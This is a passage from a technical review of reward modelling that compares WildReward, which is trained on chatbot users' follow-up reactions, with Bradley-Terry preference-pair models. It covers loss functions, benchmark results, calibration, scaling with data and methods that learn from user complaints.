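The losses behind these reward models are closely related. A binary classifier applies a sigmoid to the score of one response. Bradley-Terry applies the same sigmoid to the difference between two scores. Ordinal regression uses several thresholds in place of one:

P(label is above level k) = sigmoid(s − threshold k)

With two levels and a threshold of zero, this is an ordinary binary model. The quantity s can be a single score or the difference between two scores, which gives four combinations.

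| What the label describes | Two levels | More than two levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One response | Binary classifier | Ordinal regression, as in WildReward |
| The difference between two responses | Bradley-Terry | Ordinal regression on graded preferences |

(WildReward also predicts the chance of being above each level, though its published loss doesn't require those chances to come from a single score.)

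More levels give a finer measurement of s, but whether a and c cancel depends only on whether s is a single score or a difference. WildReward's common scale therefore doesn't come from ordinal regression. A binary classifier trained on the same reactions would also have a common scale, with the same prompt effects in it.

### Graded preferences

Afsharrad and colleagues developed the lower right-hand case, in which annotators say how much better one response is. Suppose annotators choose among five levels, separated by thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and response A scores 1.5 points more than response B. The model predicts that 50% of annotators will call A much better, 23% better, 15% about equal, 7% worse and 5% much worse. The model learns the thresholds along with the scores during training.

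The method relies on two theorems. If swapping the two responses reverses the labels, the thresholds must be symmetric around zero, as they are in this example. If the model places every training example between the right thresholds, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up all scores and thresholds by the same factor. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on large thresholds.

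Graded labels mainly help a reward model predict how much better one response is than the other. On 448 held-out comparisons with seven levels, the symmetric version predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. The best of three reward models trained with older methods, with thresholds fitted after training, reached 16% and 49%. The advantage is less consistent for picking the better response. Across two benchmarks, two training sets and three base models, the symmetric version had the best average in 7 of 12 comparisons.

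The model is trained only on the difference between the two scores, so adding f(x) to both still changes nothing. An annotator who calls one answer "much better" may be comparing an excellent answer with a decent one, or a poor answer with a disastrous one.

### Quality as a probability distribution

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats a response's quality as uncertain. The reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. With only three ratings, suppose A has probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for ratings 1, 2 and 3, and B has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A wins with a 2 against a 1, or with a 3 against a 1 or a 2, so the chance is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The chance of a tie is 0.29.

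Bradley-Terry is a special case of the general idea, in which ratings can take any value. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The difference between the two ratings follows a logistic distribution.
2. The mean of that distribution is the difference between two fixed quality scores.
3. Its scale is 1.

These assumptions nearly amount to the conclusion, since the sigmoid is the cumulative curve of a standard logistic distribution. The result is still useful because it shows what Bradley-Terry leaves out. A distribution over ratings can have two peaks when some people love a response and others hate it, but Bradley-Terry gives each response one score and a fixed amount of noise.

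Preference pairs don't fix the absolute level of ratings, even on a scale that stops at 9. The bound limits how far ratings can shift, but a model that is certain of a 9 for one response and an 8 for the other predicts the same preference as a model that is certain of a 2 and a 1. The paper's analysis shows that the loss pushes the chosen response towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, even if both are good.

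To anchor the ratings, the paper adds labels that call each response good, normal or bad, and trains the model to keep their ratings within 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. For general data, these pointwise labels came from an AI annotator, with simple manual corrections. Adding them changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it also cut the calibration error on RewardBench, one of the four, from 10.6% to 5.2%. This roughly fits the invariance argument, since a model can rank responses well without accurately measuring how good any of them is.

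Even without these labels, the 32-billion-parameter model generally rated 100 good responses above 5 and 100 bad ones below 5. It can't have learned where responses belong on the scale from the pairs, so this probably came from the underlying language model. The method derives the ratings from the probabilities that the language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9, and language models are trained on text that includes many ratings out of ten.

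### Replacing Bradley-Terry with a classifier

Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need Bradley-Terry, because any model that ranks responses in the right order is enough to choose the best one. They split each pair into two examples, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train an ordinary classifier that sees one response at a time. They then use the classifier's logit as the reward.

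This argument supports using a classifier's loss on pairs, but it doesn't show that thumbs and complaints from chat logs can replace pairs, because the labels are very different. When developers split a pair, each prompt supplies one win and one loss, so its average label is 50% whether the request was easy or hard. In the earlier example, the classifier would learn 73% and 27% for the two responses to the easy request, and 88% and 12% for the two responses to the hard one. The effect of the prompt cancelled when the annotator compared the two responses. Single reactions to the same four responses would keep that effect, giving 92% and 82% for the easy request, and 50% and 12% for the hard one.

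The supporting theorem has a similar limit. If the data follow Bradley-Terry, the classifier's logit is at least the true reward minus a constant, which is the same for all responses only if they all face the same pool of opponents. With a shared pool, the logit also ranks responses by true reward, because a response's chance of winning increases with its reward. The lower bound alone would not guarantee this ranking. When opponents come from the same prompt, the pool changes with the prompt, so the guarantee covers only responses to the same prompt.

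Some uses of a reward model also depend on the size of the gap between rewards, as well as their order. In the example, the classifier's logits for the easy request are +1 and −1, a gap of 2, while the Bradley-Terry gap is 1. Best-of-N selection picks the same response with either model. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, β, so the classifier's rewards would move the policy further from its starting point.

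Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with small models on top of fixed text embeddings, and measured how much each reward model improved best-of-500 selection. The labels came from existing reward models, with noise added. Bradley-Terry models did better than classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and worse when there were more errors. Human labels probably have error rates above 10%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so if their mistakes were independent, each of them erred on about 16% of comparisons.

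### Comparing answers to different prompts

Preference pairs would put responses on a common scale if annotators also compared responses to different prompts, such as a poem and an answer to a tax question. These comparisons would link the prompts, so only one constant would remain undetermined for the whole dataset.

Another reason to compare responses across prompts, according to Sun and colleagues, is that the labels are more accurate. A model's responses to one prompt are often similar, so annotators make more mistakes when comparing them. In one of their worked cases, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. Their formula gives 77.8% for cross-prompt pairs if average quality also varies between prompts, with three times the variance found among responses to a single prompt. But three-quarters of the variation that annotators then respond to comes from differences between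 prompts, which don't help a reward model choose between two answers to the same question.

In the paper's experiments, cross-prompt labels still improved best-of-500 selection. The benefit was largest when the two responses to each prompt were close in quality, and smaller when they were far apart. But larger gaps are harder to estimate accurately. The paper's error bounds are worst when nearly everyone prefers the same response, because a small error in a percentage near 100 becomes a large error in the gap, so it recommends comparing responses of fairly similar quality.

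The theorem behind the recommendation assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the true difference in quality, so comparing a poem with a tax answer is no harder than comparing two poems with the same difference. That was true in the experiments because the annotators were reward models, which simply subtracted one score from another. People might find the question baffling or choose the kind of text they like more, which would bring back the prompt effect. The experiments also can't show whether cross-prompt labels create a meaningful common scale. If the simulated annotators were trained on same-prompt pairs, as most open reward models are, the overall level of their scores on each prompt was already arbitrary.

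## How do feedback-trained reward models score against preference-pair models?

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight reward models from 2024 on four public benchmarks, with mixed results. A preference-pair model from 2025 built on the same Qwen3 model beats WildReward by 7 to 10 points on six of the seven scores. The two are level on the seventh, which measures resistance to attractive formatting. Peng and colleagues also report that WildReward is better calibrated than preference-pair models and that its scores are more comparable across queries, but neither test rules out simpler explanations.

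### What the benchmarks measure

Each item in these benchmarks has a prompt and several responses, at least one of which is known to be better than another. The reward model scores each response and gets the item right if the better one scores higher.

*RewardBench* (2024) covers chat, reasoning and safety. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), it has 2,985 prompts, and many of its pairs come from two older chatbot benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Other pairs compare working code with buggy code, or a refusal with an answer.

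RM-Bench tests whether a reward model's scores reflect subtle changes in content rather than differences in style, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models. On the Easy level, the correct response is also the longer or more elaborately formatted one. On Normal, both responses have the same style. On Hard, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. A reward model that always gave the more elaborately formatted response the higher score would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

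*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which has two parts. PPE Human contains 16,038 pairs of responses that visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous chatbots, voted on. PPE Correctness contains 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and a program can check which responses are right. On this part, Peng and colleagues used a best-of-N test, in which the reward model picks from N responses instead of two.

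JudgeBench has 350 pairs of responses to questions from hard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one response is right and the other is wrong.

Only PPE Human consists entirely of ordinary people's choices. The other benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model can recognise correct, safe or relevant answers.

### WildReward and eight older models

The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward with the best of the eight baselines on each test.

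| Test | WildReward-8B (%) | Best baseline (%) | Name and size of that baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 | INF-ORM, 70B |
| RM-Bench Easy | 83.5 | 92.2 | Nemotron, 70B |
| RM-Bench Normal | 78.4 | 80.0 | INF-ORM, 70B |
| RM-Bench Hard | 69.7 | 62.8 | InternLM2, 20B |
| PPE Human | 62.5 | 64.6 | Athene, 8B |
| PPE Correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 | INF-ORM, 70B |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 | INF-ORM, 70B |

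WildReward has the highest score on two of the seven tests. This is a demanding comparison, because no single baseline is best on every test and most of the top-scoring baselines are much larger than WildReward. Compared with only the four baselines of its own size, 8 billion parameters, WildReward leads on three tests. The third is RM-Bench Normal, where the best of those four scores 76.6.

WildReward beats the much larger 70B models on only some tests, although Peng and colleagues write that it surpasses them. It scores higher than Nemotron on four of the seven tests (on JudgeBench by 0.2 points) and higher than INF-ORM on two. If RM-Bench's three levels are averaged into one score, WildReward-8B averages 71.5 across the five scores, behind INF-ORM (73.9) and Nemotron (71.9) but ahead of the other six baselines.

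Several of these gaps are small, and Peng and colleagues give no error bars. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so a score near 66% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the deficit there could be partly chance. The 1.2-point lead on PPE Correctness could also be partly chance. PPE Human is large enough that the 2.1-point deficit there is probably real.

On RM-Bench, INF-ORM drops from 92.1 on Easy to 54.0 on Hard, and the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model drops from 88.9 to 42.1, which is worse than guessing. WildReward drops by only 14 points and has the highest average over the three levels in the table (77.2). One possible reason for the smaller drop is that an annotator who sees two responses side by side may be drawn to the better-looking one, while a chatbot user has no plainer version to compare. But InternLM2 also learned from preference pairs and drops by only 17 points,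 so pairs don't always produce a strong preference for style.

WildReward's largest deficit is on RewardBench, probably the least informative of the seven scores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that top models with higher RewardBench scores produced worse policies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) evaluated 31 open reward models and found that an increase in RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 didn't reliably come with gains on seven newer benchmarks. It also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

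Four of the eight baselines beat WildReward on PPE Human, a result that is harder to dismiss. If users' reactions were a better guide to what people want than annotators' choices, a feedback-trained model should do well on this benchmark.

### What else differed between the models

Several of the baselines don't use plain Bradley-Terry training, which Peng and colleagues describe as the conventional method and contrast with WildReward's ordinal regression. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list Skywork-Reward, InternLM2 and INF-ORM among models with altered loss functions, and ArmoRM among those with an altered architecture. ArmoRM learns to predict ratings of single responses on qualities such as helpfulness, then learns from preference pairs how to weigh those qualities. Nemotron also combines ratings with pairs. Both models learned partly from pointwise labels, as WildReward did, but their ratings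 came from paid annotators or language models.

The departures from Bradley-Terry probably explain little of the difference in scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared several 27-billion-parameter reward models derived from Google's Gemma, and the original Skywork-Reward model had a higher average score than every variant with a modified loss. They caution that this may hold only for that family of models.

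The original Skywork-Reward models were trained on about 80,000 pairs, fewer than half of WildReward's 186,000 examples, so training set size doesn't obviously favour the baselines either.

The underlying language model is a more serious confound. WildReward starts from Qwen3, released in 2025, and the baselines start from older models. The evidence doesn't clearly show that the newer model helps WildReward. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained several base models on the same 26 million preference pairs, and the version built on Llama 3.1, from 2024, beat the one built on Qwen3-8B by between 3 and 10 points on all seven of their benchmarks. The choice of base model can therefore change a score by more than most of the gaps between WildReward and the baselines, and a newer base model isn't always better for reward modeling.

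WildReward also differs in its input. According to THU-KEG's model card, it receives each conversation inside a written instruction to judge the user's satisfaction, with a description of each point on the scale. WildReward-8B starts from an instruction-following version of Qwen3, so it could probably have done this task to some extent before training on any user feedback. Peng and colleagues don't report how well the untrained model does with the same instruction, so it is unclear how much of WildReward's score comes from training on WildChat.

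### The same base models trained on preference pairs

Skywork-Reward-V2 offers a closer comparison because it includes reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss alone and built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the two base models Peng and colleagues used. Liu, Zeng and colleagues published it in July 2025, seven months before WildReward. Peng and colleagues cite the paper but leave its models out of their table.

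The scores come from two papers, but they should be comparable. Seven of WildReward's eight baselines also appear in the main tables of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and every score that both papers report matches to the first decimal place.

| Test | WildReward-4B | Skywork-V2, Qwen3-4B | WildReward-8B | Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 83.6 | 93.4 | 86.0 | 93.7 |
| RM-Bench Easy | 82.0 | 92.1 | 83.5 | 91.9 |
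| RM-Bench Normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.4 | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 68.6 | 67.9 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| PPE Human | 61.6 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 70.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 63.6 | 74.7 | 65.6 | 75.1 |
| JudgeBench | 61.1 | 69.5 | 66.0 | 73.4 |

WildReward beats the older models on PPE Correctness but trails a newer Skywork model by about 10 points. On PPE Human it trails by 8. Even the smallest model in the Skywork series, with 0.6 billion parameters, beats WildReward-8B on both parts of PPE and on JudgeBench, though WildReward-8B scores higher on RewardBench and on the RM-Bench average.

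Only the result on RM-Bench Hard holds up. WildReward matches the Skywork models there, although it is 7 or 8 points behind them when both responses have the same style. WildReward-8B scores 14 points lower on Hard than on Easy, while its Skywork counterpart scores 22 points lower. So WildReward seems less sensitive to style than a preference-pair model with the same base, but also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

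The comparison still doesn't isolate the type of feedback, because Skywork-Reward-V2 had about 140 times as many training examples. That difference may matter less than it appears to. In a preliminary run by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher average score over six benchmarks than INF-ORM, the best earlier open model, after training on about 290,000 curated pairs, only about one and a half times the size of WildReward's dataset. But that Llama model was the base model that did best with their data, so the result doesn't show how Qwen3 would have scored with the same number of pairs.

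The quality of the pairs mattered more. Liu, Zeng and colleagues began with 40 million public pairs from more than 40 sources. In the first stage, human annotators checked a small part of the data, and language models used those checked pairs as examples to label similar ones. In the second stage, reward models from the first stage helped filter the rest without further human work.

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model. In one experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In another, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average from 71.0 to 71.4. Annotators who also had written guidelines, a search engine and other tools raised it to 74.2.

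The advantage of preference pairs in the table above therefore comes from carefully checked pairs. A developer who can't pay for annotation would have to choose between chat logs and public pairs like those that added nothing in Liu, Zeng and colleagues' test. WildReward's results against the 2024 models suggest that chat logs could be a reasonable choice, though nobody has tested the two options on the same base model.

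### Newer benchmarks

Some preference-pair models may score too high on the older benchmarks, because the prompts in those benchmarks mostly come from public tests and could overlap with public training data. To try to avoid this, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* from unpublished conversations. Most items have one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them. Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

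Skywork-Reward-V2 also did well on the new prompts, so overlap with training data can't explain all of the series' success. Its Llama-based 8-billion-parameter version came first with 84.1%, ahead of a 72-billion-parameter LLM judge called LMUnit (82.1%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%). The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 78.4%, close to the 78.2% its developers report. The hardest area was following exact instructions, such as answering without the letter u, where even the top model chose correctly only 66% of the time.

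The Ties part of RewardBench 2 tests the distances between scores. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should give them similar scores, all clearly above the score of any wrong answer. Malik and colleagues check whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 72.9% on Ties, while LMUnit scored 90.1%. Users should be equally satisfied with "red" and "green", so this test might suit a reward model trained on individual user reactions. Peng and colleagues don't report a RewardBench 2 score, although the benchmark came out eight months before their paper.

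Anyone who runs that test now will have to check for overlap in the other direction, because some of the test prompts may be in WildReward's training data. The unpublished conversations in RewardBench 2 came from WildChat, and WildReward was trained on data from a larger WildChat release that came out later.

Preference-pair models from 2025 still scored near the top of reward-model benchmarks in 2026. In the middle of that year, Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects benchmark results, listed an experimental version of Skywork-Reward-V2 first on RewardBench (97.8%), RM-Bench (96.0%) and PPE Human (79.8%). Liu, Zeng and colleagues had added discarded pairs, with the labels reversed, to this version's training data. Such a page can easily miss new results, so stronger reward models may exist.

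Rankings on fixed benchmarks also depend on which examples the benchmarks contain. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) describes a method that searches a large pool of prompts for the responses on which two reward models disagree most, then asks a strong language model which response is better. Retesting ten reward models this way markedly changed their ranking. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested reward models on inputs altered to imitate real-world variation. The models coped well in objective areas but were brittle in subjective ones. A difference of a few points on a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of which reward model is better at judging, for example, a short story.

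These doubts apply to all the models, but outsiders have scrutinized WildReward's scores less than Skywork-Reward-V2's. Only WildReward's developers appear to have published an evaluation of it, and THU-KEG's model card shows 14 downloads in a month.

### Calibration

Accuracy is how often a reward model picks the better response. Calibration is how well the model's confidence in a choice predicts whether that choice is correct. If a well-calibrated model is 90% confident in each of 100 choices, about 90 of them should be correct.

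Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group the model's choices by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. Suppose a reward model makes 100 choices with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 62 right. The gaps are 10 and 2 points, so the error is 6 points.

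WildReward doesn't directly produce a confidence for a pair, so Peng and colleagues computed one from the difference between the two scores:

confidence = sigmoid(a × difference + b)

When a and b were fitted to one half of RM-Bench Normal, the error on the other half was 2.76% for WildReward and 8.81% for ArmoRM.

WildReward was expected to do well because ordinal regression uses probabilities as scores. But the fitted formula removes the original scale. If every WildReward score were ten times as large, the fitted coefficient a would be ten times smaller and the confidences would be the same. The test therefore can't show that the probabilities themselves are well calibrated or that ordinal regression produced the result.

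A reward model can also have a low calibration error without informative scores. If a model were right 78% of the time and its score differences were unrelated to whether it was right, the fit would set *a* close to zero and give every choice a confidence of 78%. The calibration error would then be close to zero, but the confidences would be useless for finding mistakes.

WildReward's score differences help identify which of its choices are more reliable. When Peng and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2, about half of the pairs remained and accuracy rose to 87%. If this was the 8-billion-parameter version, which is right 78.4% of the time overall, its accuracy on the other half must be about 70%. A developer could use WildReward's choices for the pairs above this threshold and send the rest to a stronger model or a person.

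It remains unclear whether WildReward is better calibrated than preference-pair models. Bradley-Terry score differences also correspond to probabilities, and Peng and colleagues don't report the same accuracy figures for any baseline. They report a calibration error for only one baseline, ArmoRM, which has the lowest accuracy of any model on RM-Bench Normal. ArmoRM was also trained partly on ratings, so it is not a good proxy for Bradley-Terry reward models in general.

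### Comparing scores on different prompts

The last test checks whether scores are comparable across queries. Peng and colleagues took 5,000 examples from a held-out part of WildChat and labelled each response as positive or negative according to the user's reaction. They discarded surplus negatives to balance the two groups, which left about 1,000 examples. Two authors then read the negatives and removed any that either thought reflected personal taste, leaving 948 examples.

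WildReward's ROC-AUC was well above those of the preference-pair models. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. Since the two examples nearly always have different prompts, ranking responses to the same prompt correctly is not enough for a high ROC-AUC.

The result fits the theory, because preference pairs leave the overall level of the scores on each prompt undetermined. But a high ROC-AUC can come largely from the prompt effect. Take the earlier example of an easy request whose two responses please 92% and 82% of users, and a hard request whose two responses please 50% and 12%. If all four cases are equally common, three ways of scoring them give these results:

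| How the score is computed | ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- |
| The true share of users pleased | 0.85 |
| The request alone, ignoring the response | 0.79 |
| A perfect ranking of responses to the same request, with the same average score for every request | 0.66 |

The reward model that does not use the response easily outscores the one that always picks the better response, but only the second would be useful for best-of-N selection. Real data will give different numbers. Peng and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the request, so their results don't show how much of WildReward's lead comes from the prompt effect. WildReward still appears to be the better tool for finding unhappy users in a service like WildChat, because that prediction should include the prompt effect.

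The test set also resembles WildReward's training data in ways unrelated to response quality. Both come from the same log, and gpt-oss-120b labelled both using the follow-up messages. Some labels may reflect its own judgement of the response. WildReward could learn the patterns in these labels from 186,000 examples, while the baselines had none. A fairer test of generalisation would use another chatbot's log and labels from another source.

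Removing complaints about personal taste should have made the test fairer to the baselines. But the filter removed only about 50 examples, roughly one in ten of the negatives, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) judged half to be personal in their own sample. Many complaints about taste probably remain in the test, unless WildChat users are unusual or the two teams defined personal taste very differently. The check also covered only the complaints, so any response that the labeller wrongly marked as pleasing its user remains in the test.

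## Do they scale, and do they work on new queries?

Peng and colleagues call their approach "inherently data scalable" because it learns from conversations people are already having. The argument depends on three claims: more labels are cheap to collect, more labels make a better reward model, and the reward model can judge responses to prompts from outside the log. Labels are cheap for a company with a popular chatbot but scarce for everyone else. More of them probably help, especially if they come from many people. WildReward also works on prompts from outside the log, but the evidence that it trains a policy better than a preference-pair model does comes from one experiment, which compared it with one weak preference-pair model.

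### How many labels a log yields

WildChat-4.8M has about 4.8 million conversations, and WildReward's training set has about 186,000 examples, or one for every 26 conversations. If Peng and colleagues used only the 3.2 million non-toxic conversations, the ratio is one for every 17. A conversation that ends after the first response yields no examples, and most follow-up messages are neutral.

The yield also depends on what counts as feedback. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify user messages from an earlier WildChat release. Excluding opening requests, 36% of the messages were new attempts that contained some feedback, and another 2% were positive. The total is about twice the 18% that Peng and colleagues found, partly because Jin and colleagues include users who refine a request without complaining. Jin and colleagues expect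 users to give more feedback once they know that models learn from it. Better chatbots could reduce feedback by giving users less to complain about.

Peng and colleagues don't report what the labelling cost, but we can make a rough estimate. If 18% of follow-ups contain feedback, gpt-oss-120b had to process nearly a million of them to find the 174,000 or so labels that didn't come from neighbouring turns. Each case, including the instructions, request, response and next message, might come to 1,500 tokens (word fragments). At a hypothetical $1 per million tokens, the whole job would cost about $1,500, or just under a cent per usable example. Paying people even 50 cents per comparison would cost $93,000 for the same number.

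This estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the log. WildChat gave its users free access to GPT models, so somebody had to pay for every response. A company with its own chatbot has already covered that cost, but other developers depend on the few public logs. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, attribute the shortage of open logs to the lack of a good method for learning from them. Privacy and competition seem at least as likely to be the reasons companies don't publish theirs.

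Preference pairs have also become cheaper, because language models now do much of the labelling. The sizes of the first four collections in this table come from *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to build preference pairs from users' complaints.

| Collection | Examples | Source of the judgements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | 20,324 | Human annotators |
| Anthropic HH | 118,263 | Human annotators |
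| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | GPT-4 |
| WildFeedback | 20,281 | GPT-4o, based on users' messages |
| WildReward's training data | about 186,000 | gpt-oss-120b, based on users' messages |
| Skywork-Reward-V2's training data | 26 million | Language models and reward models, starting from pairs that people had checked |

WildReward has more training data than either human-annotated collection in the table, but far less than Skywork-Reward-V2. A developer would need 450 to 670 million conversations at WildChat's yield to match Skywork-Reward-V2's 26 million examples. So chat logs are much cheaper than human annotators, but not obviously cheaper than AI-labelled pairs, which developers can make for any prompt.

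### Does more data help?

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset in two series. The dataset sizes matched across the series, but one series had ten times as many unique users as the other. Accuracy on RM-Bench Normal generally rose with the amount of data, and models trained on more users were consistently more accurate for the same amount of data.

Extra users should help because people differ in how easily they are pleased. Suppose this leniency has a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logit scale, and a log contains 1,000 reactions to poems. If 10 users contributed equally, their average leniency will typically differ from the population average by 1.5/√10, or 0.47. With 100 users, the typical error is 0.15. A reward model could learn that error as a difference in quality between poems and other responses.

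But the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. With the number of examples fixed, cutting the number of users to a tenth means taking ten times as many examples from each. People often return to the same topics, so the datasets with fewer users probably had less varied requests too. They also had to rely on heavier users, who may differ from other users. The user counts are approximate because WildChat didn't require an account.

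Preference pairs, like implicit feedback, can come from a large number of people. Chatbot Arena, for example, collects them from anyone who visits its site.

Jin and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained a policy on pairs that each contained a response and a rewritten version of it. Data from 1,268 users produced a better policy than about as much data from 10 users. But their test covered 100 users and partly measured how well responses suited each person's tastes, so a policy trained on only 10 people's tastes was likely to do poorly.

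Adding data did little without a filter. When Jin and colleagues used all their rewritten responses, the policy gained about 3 points on both their user-based test and standard benchmarks. When they kept only high-quality pairs and dropped rewrites that scored below the original, it gained 23 and 18 points, respectively. The scores came from Athene-RM-8B, one of the preference-pair models that Peng and colleagues used as a baseline, so even a large log may still need a preference-pair model to make it useful.

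### Turning complaints into preference pairs

WildFeedback, first released as a preprint in 2024, also starts from WildChat. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o look for messages that expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, using nine criteria for each. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators at a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. GPT-4o then summarised what the user seemed to want, such as short and direct answers, and wrote a new response with that summary as an instruction. Each preference pair ranked the new response above the one the user had criticised. In other versions, a smaller model such as Llama 3 wrote both responses, one with the summary and one without it.

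The user never saw the new response, so calling it better is an assumption. Shi and colleagues tested this assumption on 500 samples, using GPT-4o as the judge. When the judge was not shown the summary, it often preferred responses written without the summary. When it was given the summary as a checklist, it preferred the intended response in more than 70% of the pairs where GPT-4o had written that response, but in only about half of the pairs where a smaller model had. The team discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check. They report that policies fine-tuned on the resulting data improved on standard benchmarks and on a test that used such checklists.

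One version of Jin and colleagues' approach, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, builds similar pairs. They had a language model summarise each user's preferences from their past conversations, and gave the policy this summary, called a persona, along with the prompt. They also replaced all the chatbot's responses in the log with ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because they didn't want to train Llama on GPT's output. They left the users' messages unchanged, so the feedback may not fit the new responses. For example, a user might have written "you forgot the dates" about ChatGPT's answer, while Llama's replacement includes the dates but has some other fault.

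The other version doesn't need a user complaint. It uses online DPO with Athene, an existing reward model, and includes the persona in Athene's input. The requests and personas come from the log, but the preferences between responses come from Athene.

### Do new queries require a reward model?

Methods like these train a policy on a fixed set of pairs, but the policy can still get better at answering prompts it has never seen. Results from Jin and colleagues show this on two benchmarks whose prompts don't come from WildChat, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Peng and colleagues argue that such methods can't generalise to new queries or support online DPO, because they don't train a reward model. They are right that a fixed set of pairs supplies no training signal for a prompt outside the set, whereas a reward model can score any number of new responses to it.

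| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Fixed pairs, rewrites made without the user's feedback | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Fixed pairs, rewrites made with the user's feedback | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Online DPO, reward model without personas | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Online DPO, reward model with personas | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Fixed pairs raised both scores a lot, but rewrites made without the users' feedback did nearly as well, so the feedback accounted for only 0.5 and 1.2 points of the gains. The feedback helped more on real WildChat requests, where it raised the win rate against ChatGPT's original responses from 46.3% to 52.0%.

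Online DPO did better still, which supports the view that scoring fresh responses helps. Jin and colleagues suggest that the fixed pairs also did worse partly because the training prompts differed from the benchmark prompts. However, the reward model had learned from preference pairs, and adding personas from the log hardly changed the benchmark scores. The experiment shows that a method based on chat logs can use online DPO without training a new reward model.

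In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out the faulty step in a mathematical solution without giving the right answer. Training on the corrected solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 26.3% to 33.1%, even though all the training conversations were about mathematics.

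Developers can also train a reward model on a fixed set of pairs. Pairs mined from logs have the same form as other preference pairs, so developers could fit a Bradley-Terry model to WildFeedback's 20,281 pairs and use it for online DPO. Even a policy trained directly with DPO implies a reward that can score any response to any prompt.

A reward model trained on mined pairs might not be good. In WildFeedback's main version, GPT-4o wrote every preferred response and the chatbots in the log wrote the rejected ones, so the reward model could get most pairs right by recognising GPT-4o's style. This is less of a problem in the versions where one model wrote both responses. Peng and colleagues didn't train a reward model on pairs mined from WildChat, although it would have been a natural baseline because it uses the same log.

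It is also unclear how often a separate reward model is worth training. Malik and colleagues cite reports that simpler methods that train the policy directly work better in many cases.

### Learning from the follow-up itself

A language model can often correct a response after reading the user's complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on this instead of a reward model or preference pairs. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, then objects when the model adds a full sentence to its "yes".

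For each such exchange, the method computes the probability of every token in the original response twice, once from the conversation alone and once with the user's follow-up added to the prompt. The training signal for token i is

A(i) = log [ P(token i, given the conversation and the follow-up) / P(token i, given the conversation alone) ]

If the follow-up lowers a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.15, A is ln(0.25), or about −1.39, and training makes that token less likely. If the follow-up raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, A is about 0.59 and training makes the token more likely. In the example, "yes" becomes more likely and the unwanted words after it become less likely. When the follow-up is about something else, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the policy hardly changes, so no labeller has to remove neutral messages.

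Unlike WildReward's categories, this signal uses the content of the complaint. It also identifies which parts of the response were at fault.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contain about 50,000 exchanges. They then repeated the training with 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

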